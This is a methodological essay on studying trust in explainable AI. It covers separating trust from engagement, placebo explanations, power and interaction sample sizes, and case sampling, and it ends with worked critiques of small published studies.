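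Chen and colleagues measured engagement with a score, which they don't define, for how much it changed between phases. They also compared questionnaire ratings of satisfaction, complexity, reliability, trust and accuracy before and after the task, and used these ratings as evidence about both engagement and trust. A rise in rated reliability could therefore count as more engagement, more trust or both, and the study could not show that one had risen without the other.

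The results suggest that perceived reliability and trust need to be measured separately. With written explanations, rated reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048), while rated trust went from 5.17 to 4.89 (p = 0.37). With labelled pictures, rated reliability rose from 5.28 to 6.00 (p = 0.005), while rated trust went from 5.33 to 5.06 (p = 0.42). Chen and colleagues take the rise in rated reliability with written explanations as a sign that such explanations can improve trust, even though rated trust didn't rise.

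The ratings don't match the other measure of engagement either. The labelled pictures produced the clearest rise in reliability but no significant change in the engagement score (p = 0.78). Entering confidence levels significantly changed the score (p = 0.006) but not reliability (p = 0.32). Chen and colleagues report that written explanations increased engagement, but the score fell from 0.139 in the second phase to 0.067 in the third.

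Even the rise in perceived reliability may be unrelated to the explanations. The questions before the task were about AI in general, such as people's experience with ChatGPT, while those afterwards were about the meal assistant. Someone who found the meal assistant more reliable than ChatGPT would show a rise whatever support they received. The published list of earlier questions includes none explicitly about trust, so it isn't clear what the "before" figure for trust measures. The study also lacked a comparison group that went through all three phases without support.

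### Reading the explanation or reading the evidence

Warren and colleagues' study shows why it matters what people engage with. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third group a sentence that only restated the verdict and certainty. Participants chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and ticked the information they had based that choice on.

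In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false. Participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to draw attention to the system. A participant may therefore be absorbed in the task but barely engaged with the AI, and a measure such as total time would not distinguish between the two kinds of engagement.

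In the final experiment, participants with more trust in the AI reported using its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the documents less (r = −0.29). Suppose a researcher had standardised the two kinds of use and added them into one engagement score. If they were unrelated to each other, the score's correlation with trust would be

(0.26 − 0.29) / √2 = −0.02.

The researcher would conclude that engagement had nothing to do with trust, when it had two opposite relationships with it.

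Neither correlation establishes a cause. People who distrusted the AI may have opened the documents to check it, as several said they did, and others may have lost trust because of what they read there. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", which suggests that explanations can prompt checking too. But they can also replace checking, as 83% of people who saw only the restated verdict opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with real explanations. Trust nevertheless did not differ significantly among the three groups.

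The correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation, and they rely on people's own reports of what they used. Elsewhere in the analysis, Warren and colleagues report that trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice overall (0.425) but negatively within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). That could happen only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and advice-following, and they didn't. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign, and the participants' comments fit a positive correlation.

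*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints a later version of the same study, in which the researchers call the questionnaire scores "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The correlations are unchanged, but the new name shows how easily the same answers can be read as measuring different attitudes.

### Separate scales

The easiest way to tell trust apart from engagement is to measure each with its own questionnaire, then test whether the two questionnaires measure different things (discriminant validity), using factor analysis and the correlation between the two scores within each group.

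Random error in the answers makes an observed correlation too low, so two scales can look distinct merely because both are unreliable. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2).

If trust and engagement correlate at 0.70, and the scales have alphas of 0.80 and 0.85, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.70 / √0.68, or about 0.85. This is close to 0.90, the level at which Kopka et al. would call a new scale redundant. The study by He et al. included both questionnaires but doesn't report the correlation between their scores.

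A scale that passes this test can still give misleading results. People may be able to tell engagement from trust and still trust a system more because it engaged them. Separate scales let researchers measure both changes, but not determine whether one caused the other.

### Why mediation analysis can't settle the cause

Researchers often use mediation analysis to split an explanation's effect on trust into a part that passes through engagement and a part that doesn't. Suppose an interactive explanation raises trust by 0.6 points and lengthens the session by 20 minutes. Among people with the same interface, each extra 10 minutes is associated with 0.2 points more trust. Researchers would then attribute 0.4 points (2 × 0.2) to the extra time and treat the remaining 0.2 as the explanation's direct effect.

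Random assignment justifies only the first step. It makes the groups alike on average in everything except the interface, but participants decided for themselves how long to spend. People who are inclined to trust technology may both stay longer and give higher ratings. In He and colleagues' data, general propensity to trust correlated at 0.77 with trust in the loan system. If it also correlated at 0.2 with time spent, time and trust would correlate at about 0.15 (0.77 × 0.2) even if neither affected the other.

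Statistical adjustment for propensity helps, but it corrects only for the traits that researchers measured. It also can't correct for reverse causation, where trust affects engagement, as it did for the people who read documents because they distrusted the AI. Mediation analysis can show that the data are consistent with a proposed causal path. To find out whether engagement raises trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to different amounts or kinds of engagement.

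### Placebo explanations

One way to tell trust apart from engagement is to use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no information about the decision. The idea comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which someone asked to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For twenty pages, the empty reason had no effect (24% agreed with and without it), while the real one raised agreement to 42%. People may accept an empty reason only when little depends on it, so participants with nothing to lose in an explanation study may accept a placebo they would otherwise reject.

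*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study of 30 people using a program that recommends food. It compared real explanations, placebo explanations and no explanation, and found similar trust with the real and placebo versions. But with about ten people per group, the margin of error for that comparison is nearly a full standard deviation either way. The study therefore shows that a placebo might account for the whole effect of an explanation, but doesn't establish that it does.

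Later experiments with placebo explanations had mixed results, several of which *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises. In one experiment, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they got a placebo than when they got no explanation. In another, placebos raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In a third, placebos made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

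A placebo can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made either more or less sense to humans. People who saw the less sensible ones significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. If a real explanation does better than a placebo that puts people off, part of its advantage may come from the placebo's faults.

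The best placebo explanations are hard to tell from real ones. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the size of an AI's prediction errors using charts and performance figures. Some also got a language model's explanation of the case, and others got a placebo, which was the model's explanation of a different case. The two kinds of text therefore had the same style and typical length. People judged 45.0% of cases correctly without a text, 47.9% with a real explanation and 45.8% with a placebo, but these differences weren't significant. Real explanations raised people's confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.002). Placebos raised it to 3.90, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between real and placebo texts wasn't significant either (p = 0.12). The results fit the view that much of the added confidence came from having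 a text at all. But the odds of a correct judgement with real explanations could be anywhere from 0.68 to 2.28 times the odds without a text, so the explanations may have helped by an amount the study was too small to detect.

Explanations from another case are not entirely neutral, because a careful reader may notice that they don't fit. Warren and colleagues avoided this problem by using restated verdicts, which are in effect placebos. People rated these 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for real explanations. A researcher who had only the second figure would not know that people give a fairly high rating to a sentence that tells them nothing new.

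Everyone also has to get the same introduction to the study. People can perform better simply because they believe an AI is helping them. In FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, researcher Robin Welsch suggests that this effect may have skewed many studies in favour of AI systems. If only one group hears that its system can explain itself, that alone may raise the group's trust.

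### Separating interaction from content

A static placebo controls for the presence of an explanation, but not for the effects of interacting with it. To test an interactive explanation, researchers should give the comparison group the same menus, waiting times and minimum number of views. For example, both groups could question a chat assistant, but one group's assistant would describe the applicant they are assessing and the other's would describe a different applicant.

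Researchers can vary both things at once in a two-by-two design. In this invented example, four groups rate their trust on a five-point scale:

| | Placebo content | Real content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Interactive | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Comparing only the static placebo with the interactive real explanation would suggest that the explanation raised trust by 0.6 points. The full design shows that 0.5 points of that rise come from interaction and 0.1 from content. People would have trusted the system almost as much after questioning an assistant that told them nothing about their case.

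The effects of real content and interaction don't always simply add together. If the interactive real explanation had scored 4.3, real content would have added 0.1 points in the static version and 0.5 in the interactive one. That could mean people benefit from real information only when they can ask for it. A study with only the interactive groups would show the 0.5-point gain but not that it depends on interaction, and a study with only the static groups would miss most of the gain.

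If a real explanation works partly by making people curious, forcing everyone to spend the same time on it removes some of the effect it would have outside the laboratory. Compulsory viewing also changes the behaviour of people who would otherwise have skipped the explanations. Where possible, researchers should give all groups the same opportunities to interact, record how much each group uses them, and use fixed times and minimum views only in a separate test.

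### Wrong advice as a probe

The two-by-two design can show that an explanation's content raised trust, but not that the rise was justified. Showing that requires an AI that is wrong some of the time. If an AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything do well and every kind of explanation looks good, so Palod and colleagues controlled their AI's accuracy. They also point out that the problems have to be too hard for people to solve alone, because otherwise nobody needs the explanation.

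Goodwill from a pleasant session should make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If people check the advice, they should accept less of the wrong advice, or at least the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice should widen. The results from He and colleagues look more like goodwill or persuasion than checking, because people who saw explanations followed more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Researchers could not have seen this pattern from the trust ratings alone.

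If people accept wrong advice, that doesn't prove the interaction was to blame. A one-sided written argument can persuade people through its content alone, and Steyvers and colleagues' longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. Researchers can therefore use wrong advice to test whether an explanation made people less discriminating, but they need the placebo groups to tell whether its content or the interaction was responsible. They should try out the wrong cases on a few people first and keep those that some catch and others miss, because a case can't distinguish careful participants from careless ones if everyone catches the mistake or if nothing in the case or the explanation reveals it.

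## Deciding how many people and how many decisions

An explanation study has two sample sizes, the number of people and the number of cases they judge. If either is too small, the study may not be able to answer its question, and increasing the other does little to help.

### A power calculation step by step

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To work out how many people they need, researchers have to choose the smallest effect worth detecting, the significance threshold, the power and the study design.

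The effect is the hardest of these to choose, and it is easiest to choose in ordinary units. Suppose a bank would pay for explanations only if they raised the accuracy of its loan decisions by 3 percentage points. Researchers convert this difference to Cohen's d by dividing it by the standard deviation of people's scores. In the loan study by He and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy was 11 points, so d would be 3/11, or 0.27.

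The threshold is usually 0.05. Power is usually 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. As Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note, a study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

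n per group = 15.7 / d², or roughly 16 / d².

For d = 0.4, that is about 100 people per group. The bank's 0.27 requires about 215, and halving any effect quadruples the number.

He and colleagues planned for four groups, so they measured effect size with f, the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. They chose f = 0.25, conventionally a medium effect, and 80% power. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they divided the 0.05 threshold by four, to 0.0125. They needed 244 people, or 61 per group. With a threshold of 0.05, they would have needed about 180. They recruited 352 people for these groups because they had to exclude 107 for failing attention checks or leaving data missing.

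The weak point in this calculation is the effect size, f = 0.25, which was the software's default. If three kinds of explanation all help equally and the fourth group gets no explanation, this corresponds to a d of about 0.58, or more than 6 points of accuracy. The study would usually fail to detect the 3-point improvement that our bank cares about.

Researchers often take the effect size from a pilot study instead, which is worse. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calls pilots "next to worthless" for this purpose, because estimates from 20 or so people can be far from the true effect. Brysbaert suggests d = 0.4 as a first guess at the smallest effect of interest in psychology. Pilots are useful for other purposes, such as choosing the AI's accuracy. In the loan study by He and colleagues, 20 people judged the cases without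 AI advice and got about 60% right, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70% to make its advice useful but risky.

Gelman and Carlin also warn that planning a study around the smallest important effect can make it too small, because the true effect may be smaller still. This is a danger if researchers set the smallest important effect too high to keep the sample affordable. But if the bank truly has no use for a 1-point improvement, it loses little when the study misses one.

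### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study often misses real effects. When it does detect one, it also makes the effect look too large, because only a large difference can reach significance. This table shows what happens when the true effect is d = 0.4 and the threshold is 0.05:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference (d) | Compared with the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
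| 10 | 14% | 0.94 | 2.35 times |
| 25 | 28% | 0.57 | 1.42 times |
| 50 | 51% | 0.40 | about equal |
| 100 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.70 times |

With 10 people per group, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true effect. The placebo study of a food recommender, described earlier, had groups of about this size. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that significant results always exaggerate the size of the effect when power is below 50%. Even at 50% power, the average significant estimate can be 1.4 times the true effect.

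Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as finding that an explanation lowers trust when it really raises it. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and Type S errors almost never happen. Type M errors become a problem below about 50% power, and Type S errors below about 10%.

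Whether a study is too small depends on the size of the effect. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of nearly 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and other parents 48%. Earlier research on birth ratios suggests that the true difference is less than 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

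Statisticians disagree about whether these two errors are worth calculating. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the ordinary false-positive rate already covers Type S errors, and that people can learn about exaggeration from the critical effect size (the third column of the table). In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, he and his colleagues recommend testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. Gelman, replying to Lakens, maintains that planning with the two errors is more valuable than a traditional power analysis, which can mislead without them. The critical effect size is easier to use when judging a published explanation study, because it doesn't depend on a guess about the true effect, as the exaggeration ratio does.

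Small studies that test several effects also often find at least one that is significant. Brysbaert describes simulations of a two-by-two study with 10 people per group and three real effects of medium size. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the simulated studies, but all three were significant in only 4%. A series of such studies would give most teams a result to publish, but the results would contradict each other.

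### Why claims about calibration need more people

An explanation improves calibration only if it affects people's responses to right and wrong advice, or to good and bad systems, differently, so testing for an improvement means estimating an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman calculates how many more people a study needs to estimate an interaction than to estimate a main effect.

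Suppose N people are divided equally among four groups, with a better or worse AI and with or without an explanation. Their trust ratings have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The average effect of the explanation is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the explanation's effect with the better AI minus its effect with the worse one. This combines four means, each based on N/4 people, so its standard error is

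√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of N, an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times as many people. An interaction half as large needs sixteen times as many. The table gives the approximate totals for 80% power, with all effects in standard deviations:

| Effect with better AI | Effect with worse AI | Average effect | Interaction | People for the average | People for the interaction |
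|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | none to find | 200 |

A team that recruits 200 people to detect the average effect in the top row has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If the team does detect it, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

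The "sixteen times" rule assumes that an explanation shifts trust in the same direction for good and bad systems, but somewhat more for one than the other. An explanation that helps people tell the two apart would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, as in the bottom row, and the interaction would then be the easiest effect to find. The interaction is harder to find when an explanation mainly persuades. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot study, for instance, written rationales raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The average effect is 7.8 points and the interaction is 6.4, so a study with separate groups would need about six times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the average effect.

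Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by testing the two effects separately. If the explanation significantly raises acceptance of right advice but doesn't significantly change acceptance of wrong advice, they conclude that it helped people tell right advice from wrong. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this practice among the reasons so many small interaction studies seem to have worked. The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why this reasoning fails. Only the effect on right advice came close to significance, but the interval for the difference between the two effects included zero.

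Even a fairly large study can have too few people to detect an interaction reliably. Spillner and colleagues divided 298 people into four groups and reported that explanations affected trust differently in one-step and two-step designs. Their trust scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, so the interaction's standard error was about 4 × 0.63/√298, or 0.15 points, ignoring their adjustment for people's background. The study would have had 80% power only if the true interaction were about 0.41 points or more on the five-point scale. The published means give an interaction of 0.30 points. If the true interaction were half that, a study of this size would have had less than a one-in-five chance of reaching significance, and any significant estimate would have been at least nearly twice the true size.

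The remedy is to show each person both right and wrong advice. Researchers then calculate how much more often each person accepts right advice than wrong advice, and compare these differences between the groups with and without explanations. Someone who accepts everything and someone who accepts nothing both get a difference of zero, so people's general inclination to accept advice no longer adds noise. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that measuring the same people in both conditions in effect divides d by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. Each person also supplies two scores instead of one. Together, these two effects multiply the number of people needed for the interaction by (1 − r)/2. With r = 0.5, the study in the table's second row needs 200 people instead of 800.

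It is usually safer to vary the advice each person gets but have each person work either with explanations or without them. If the same person does both, the order matters, because people can't unlearn what an explanation taught them about the system.

### Twenty decisions from one person

If 15 people each make 20 decisions, the researchers have 300 decisions but not 300 independent pieces of evidence. Some people follow nearly all advice and others hardly any, so once researchers have seen ten of a person's decisions, the next ten tell them less. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from stable differences between people. For a comparison between groups, researchers divide the number of decisions by the design effect,

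1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per person. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 300 decisions carry as much information as about 62 independent ones.

Asking each person for more decisions soon adds little. If the same 15 people made 100 decisions each, the 1,500 decisions would be worth 72 independent ones, and the figure could never exceed 15/0.2 = 75, however many decisions they made. Sixty people making 5 decisions each would also produce 300 decisions, but these would be worth 167 independent ones.

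Ignoring the overlap and treating the 300 decisions as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √4.8, or 2.2. If explanations had no effect, researchers would then find a significant difference between groups about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula understates how much extra decisions help in comparisons within a person. Comparing how often someone accepts right and wrong advice cancels out that person's general tendency to accept advice, so extra decisions keep improving precision for longer. They stop helping much once most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

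### Cases are a sample too

Researchers hope to draw conclusions about loan applicants in general, not just the ten in the study, so the applicants are a sample, just as the participants are. Judd and colleagues say psychologists often overlook this, for example by averaging each person's responses over a set of faces and then analysing only the variation between people. This analysis shows whether the result would hold for new people looking at the same faces. If researchers assume the result would also hold for new faces, they will report many effects that don't replicate.

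The shortage of cases in an explanation study is usually worst for wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues, for example, collected nearly 1,200 judgements of wrong advice, but these concerned only four students. If one of the four happened to have a misleading record that looked more convincing when participants reconsidered it, that student could account for much of the extra over-reliance in the two-step design.

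When every group sees the same cases, it doesn't matter much that some cases are harder than others, since they are harder for everyone. The problem is that the explanation may help with some cases and not with others. Roughly,

(standard error)² = A / number of people + τ² / number of cases,

where A reflects how much people vary and τ is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect from case to case. More people shrink only the first part.

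Suppose an explanation reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points on average, with a τ of 10 points. With four wrong-advice cases, the standard error from the cases alone is 10/√4, or 5 points. Even with unlimited participants, the 95% interval would extend about 16 points in each direction, because four cases are also too few to estimate τ well, and power could not exceed 29%. With 16 cases, the interval could shrink to about 5 points in each direction and power could reach 96%.

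Judd and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between cases together, but researchers still have to specify what may vary. Spillner and colleagues allowed for some students being easier to judge than others (a random intercept), but didn't report allowing the effect of the two-step design to differ between students (a random slope). Their p-value of 0.001 for over-reliance is good evidence about new people judging those four students, but much weaker evidence about new students. Adding the random slope would have reflected the uncertainty more honestly, but wouldn't have been much more informative, because four cases are too few to estimate the variation between cases well.

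The better solution is to use more cases. Showing each person 8 mistakes by an AI that is right 73% of the time takes about 30 decisions, which may tire people. Researchers can instead prepare a pool of 40 cases with wrong advice and show each person four at random. In the example above, that reduces the standard error from the cases to 1.6 points without lengthening the session. All groups have to draw from the same pool, because otherwise differences in case difficulty get mixed up with the effect of the explanation. The choice of cases can easily matter more than the explanation, as it did with the case packages in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study.

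### Planning by simulation

No simple formula gives the sample size for a study with several groups, varied people, varied cases and yes-or-no decisions. Researchers can simulate the study instead, as MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes. They generate random data many times, fit a model each time and count how many of the simulated studies produce a significant result.

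For an explanation study, the researchers first write down how often people accept right and wrong advice without explanations, how much these rates vary between people and between cases, and how much they assume explanations change them. They then simulate the decisions of, say, 200 people on 20 cases and run the planned analysis on the results. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power to within about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers can then try 400 people, or 40 cases, and see which increases power more. They should also run the simulation with no effect, to check that the analysis gives false alarms only 5% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that the same simulations also show how much significant results exaggerate the effect and how often they get its direction wrong.

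The result of a power calculation depends on the assumed variation, and researchers rarely know the actual variation in advance. They can take estimates from published data on similar tasks, and should report the power under both pessimistic and likely assumptions. Gelman tells students and colleagues never to collect data before doing a simulation. Besides helping to set the sample size, a simulation often shows that the planned analysis can't answer the question.

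### Preregistration and stopping early

Preregistration means publicly recording the plan before collecting data. It keeps the power calculation valid, because that calculation applies only to the test the researchers planned. If they choose among several outcomes after seeing the results, the real false-alarm rate is higher than the stated one. The record should include the main measure, the smallest effect of interest, the number of people and cases, the rules for excluding people, and the exact interaction they will test to support any claim about calibration. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, but neither the registration nor the power calculation, which called for 244 people, covered the language-model group they added later.

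A fixed sample size can waste money if the effect turns out to be large. In a sequential design, researchers analyse the data at planned points and may stop early. Using the 0.05 threshold each time would raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 8% with two equally spaced analyses and about 14% with five. A common correction for two analyses is to use a threshold of 0.029 at each. Studies that stop early because of a striking result still tend to overestimate the effect, for the same reason that small studies do.

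### Showing that an explanation makes no difference

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim that an explanation had no effect. They choose the smallest difference that would matter in each direction and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside those limits, they can reject, at the 5% level, any difference large enough to matter.

In He and colleagues' study, accuracy was 0.62 with the verdict alone and 0.64 with the chat that referred to people's own reasons. Based on the published standard deviations, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the chat didn't significantly improve accuracy. But it also extends past the bank's limit of 3 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful difference.

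Showing that two groups are equivalent takes slightly more people than detecting a difference between them. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 17/d² people per group, where d is now the equivalence limit. The bank would need about 230 per group. The same test applies to any claim that a placebo works as well as a real explanation, and groups of ten are far too small for it.

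## Reading a small study: a worked case

Many published explanation studies are far smaller than these calculations require, and some researchers don't report their sample size. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers, out of roughly 18,000, in which researchers tested their explanations on people, and 13 of those omit the number of participants. A small study can still be useful, but readers have to judge for themselves how strong a conclusion its numbers support.

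### Fifteen people and two loan models

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people judge loan applications with an AI's recommendations. Everyone used both a good model that was about 90% accurate and a bad one that was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the outcomes in its training data. Each person worked under one of four conditions: no explanation, a basic explanation (feature importance), a contextual one with more detail, or an interactive one that answered queries. They then rated their trust and the quality of the explanations.

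| Condition | Mean trust (1–5) | Standard deviation | Mean explanation rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.74 | 2.81 |
| Basic | 3.51 | 0.62 | 3.42 |
| Contextual | 3.87 | 0.58 | 3.76 |
| Interactive | 4.22 | 0.61 | 4.15 |

Sunny reports that trust differed significantly between the conditions (p < 0.05) and was highest with interactive explanations, as predicted. Participants also preferred short explanations they could act on to long technical ones. Sunny calls the results exploratory rather than definitive, and lists the sample size, self-reported trust and simulated setting as limitations.

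### Recomputing the test

Sunny doesn't report the test statistic or how many people were in each group, but the means and standard deviations are enough for a rough reconstruction. The test, an analysis of variance, compares how far apart the group means are with how much people vary within a group. For groups of n people each,

F = n × variance of the group means / average variance within groups.

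Here the variances are 0.281 and 0.410. Fifteen people in four groups is an average of 3.75 per group, so F is 3.75 × 0.281 / 0.410, or about 2.6. If three groups had four people and one had three, the exact F is between 2.4 and 2.7, depending on which group was smaller. With 3 and 11 degrees of freedom (the number of groups minus one, and the number of people minus the number of groups), F has to reach 3.59 to be significant at the 5% level. An F between 2.4 and 2.7 gives a p of about 0.10 to 0.12.

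This calculation assumes one trust score per person, but everyone rated two models, which makes 30 ratings. Treating those ratings as independent would be a mistake, because two ratings from the same person overlap in the same way as repeated decisions do. It would double n and raise F to about 5.1, which passes easily.

Sunny's p-value could still be right. If the published standard deviations describe single ratings, and the test used the average of each person's two ratings, F is about 5.1 / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between those two ratings. The result is significant if r is below about 0.4. People who trust one AI tend to trust another, which raises r, but a wide gap between the ratings of the good and bad models would lower it. Readers can't tell whether the p-value is right without the group sizes and a description of how Sunny combined the ratings.

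The gap between the group given interactive explanations and the group given none is 1.24 points, nearly two standard deviations. With four people in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.4. Because this is the largest of six possible comparisons, the interval needs a correction, and a standard one widens it to about −0.1 to 2.6. The true benefit could therefore be very large or close to zero. With groups this small, a gap had to be almost 1.2 points to reach significance, so any significant gap would probably overstate the true difference.

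### The power claim

According to Sunny, 15 people were enough to detect a medium effect with 80% power and a threshold of 0.01. A four-group comparison with those settings needs roughly 250 people. With 15 in total, the chance of detecting a medium effect at that threshold is about 2%. Using a slightly looser threshold, He et al. calculated a sample size of 244. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, used the ordinary 0.05 threshold and still called for 53 people in each group.

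An earlier draft, *Exploring the effects of explainability on model trust* (Sunny, 2024), gives a different number, reporting that the power analysis called for at least 150 people. Even the comparison between the good and bad models, which every participant made, would need about 50.

The design also has more cells than participants. Sunny describes it as 3 × 3 × 2 (three age bands, three levels of familiarity with AI and two models), which omits the four explanation conditions that the study is about. Including them gives 36 combinations of age, familiarity and explanation, at least 21 of which had no participants. Sunny reports that explanations influenced novices most and that experts' trust was calibrated for both models. But at least five of the 12 combinations of familiarity and explanation had one participant or none, so these findings could easily be due to a few individuals.

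### What the measures can bear

Across the four conditions, the mean explanation ratings and mean trust ratings correlate at 0.999, although group means usually correlate much more strongly than individual answers do, and four points are very few. Better explanations may have raised trust, but the halo effect would produce the same pattern. The group without explanations still averaged 2.81 on items such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works is satisfying". They were presumably rating something else, and the other groups may have been too.

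According to Sunny's abstract, interactivity also increased engagement. The web interface logged every decision and query, but the paper gives no results from those logs and no engagement score. The design also doesn't separate the effect of interacting from the effect of the information people got by interacting. The lack of decision results is the bigger problem, because they would show whether people followed the bad model's wrong advice.

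Sunny reports that people accepted the bad model more readily if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, and interprets this as a sign that people forgive errors when a process seems fair. That may be true, but it also raises a concern about calibration, since an explanation may do harm if it makes people more accepting of a model that is wrong a third of the time. Sunny also reports that people with interactive explanations were most confident in the system's reliability "particularly with the Good AI system", which suggests that these explanations may have helped calibration. The mean trust in each model under each condition would settle this, but Sunny reports only the averages over the two models.

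One passage says participants reviewed 5 loan scenarios, but another says they reviewed 15 per model. The difference matters because participants had to learn from those cases which model was better. If the cases were drawn at random, the bad model would do at least as well as the good one about 27% of the time with 5 cases, but only 7% with 15. According to the 2024 draft, the good model's 90% accuracy was measured on its training data, so the accuracy that participants' trust should be compared with may have been lower.

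The rating scale is also unclear. In the main text, people answer from 1 to 5, but the appendix describes the trust questions as "5-point Likert items" that run from 1 to 7, and the explanation questions as seven-point items. A mean of 4.22 is high on a five-point scale but close to the middle of a seven-point one. The trust questions more likely used a five-point scale, since their printed answer options stop at 5.

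The study is a reasonable argument for testing interactive explanations properly, but it is weak evidence that they raise trust. It provides almost no evidence about whether they raise it for the right reasons.

### A better small study, read closely

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) had only 34 participants but made much better use of them. Each participant reviewed nine proposed changes to Python programs, three with each of three versions of an AI reviewer built on GPT-4o, an old model. The first version only recommended accepting or rejecting the change. The second added review comments. The third also highlighted the relevant lines of code and explained how each comment followed from them.

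| Version | Mean trust (1–5) | Standard deviation | Decisions matching the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 0.81 | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| With comments | 3.77 | 0.80 | 91 of 102 (89%) |
| With comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 0.57 | 79 of 102 (77%) |

Gao and colleagues used a power analysis to estimate that they needed 34 people to detect a medium effect, assuming that a person's scores for different versions correlate at 0.5. A design with three separate groups would have needed about 159 people. Their trust questionnaire has seven of the eight items that Sunny used. They left out "I am wary of the [tool]" because an earlier validation study had found that the other items fit together better without it, so they have no measure of distrust.

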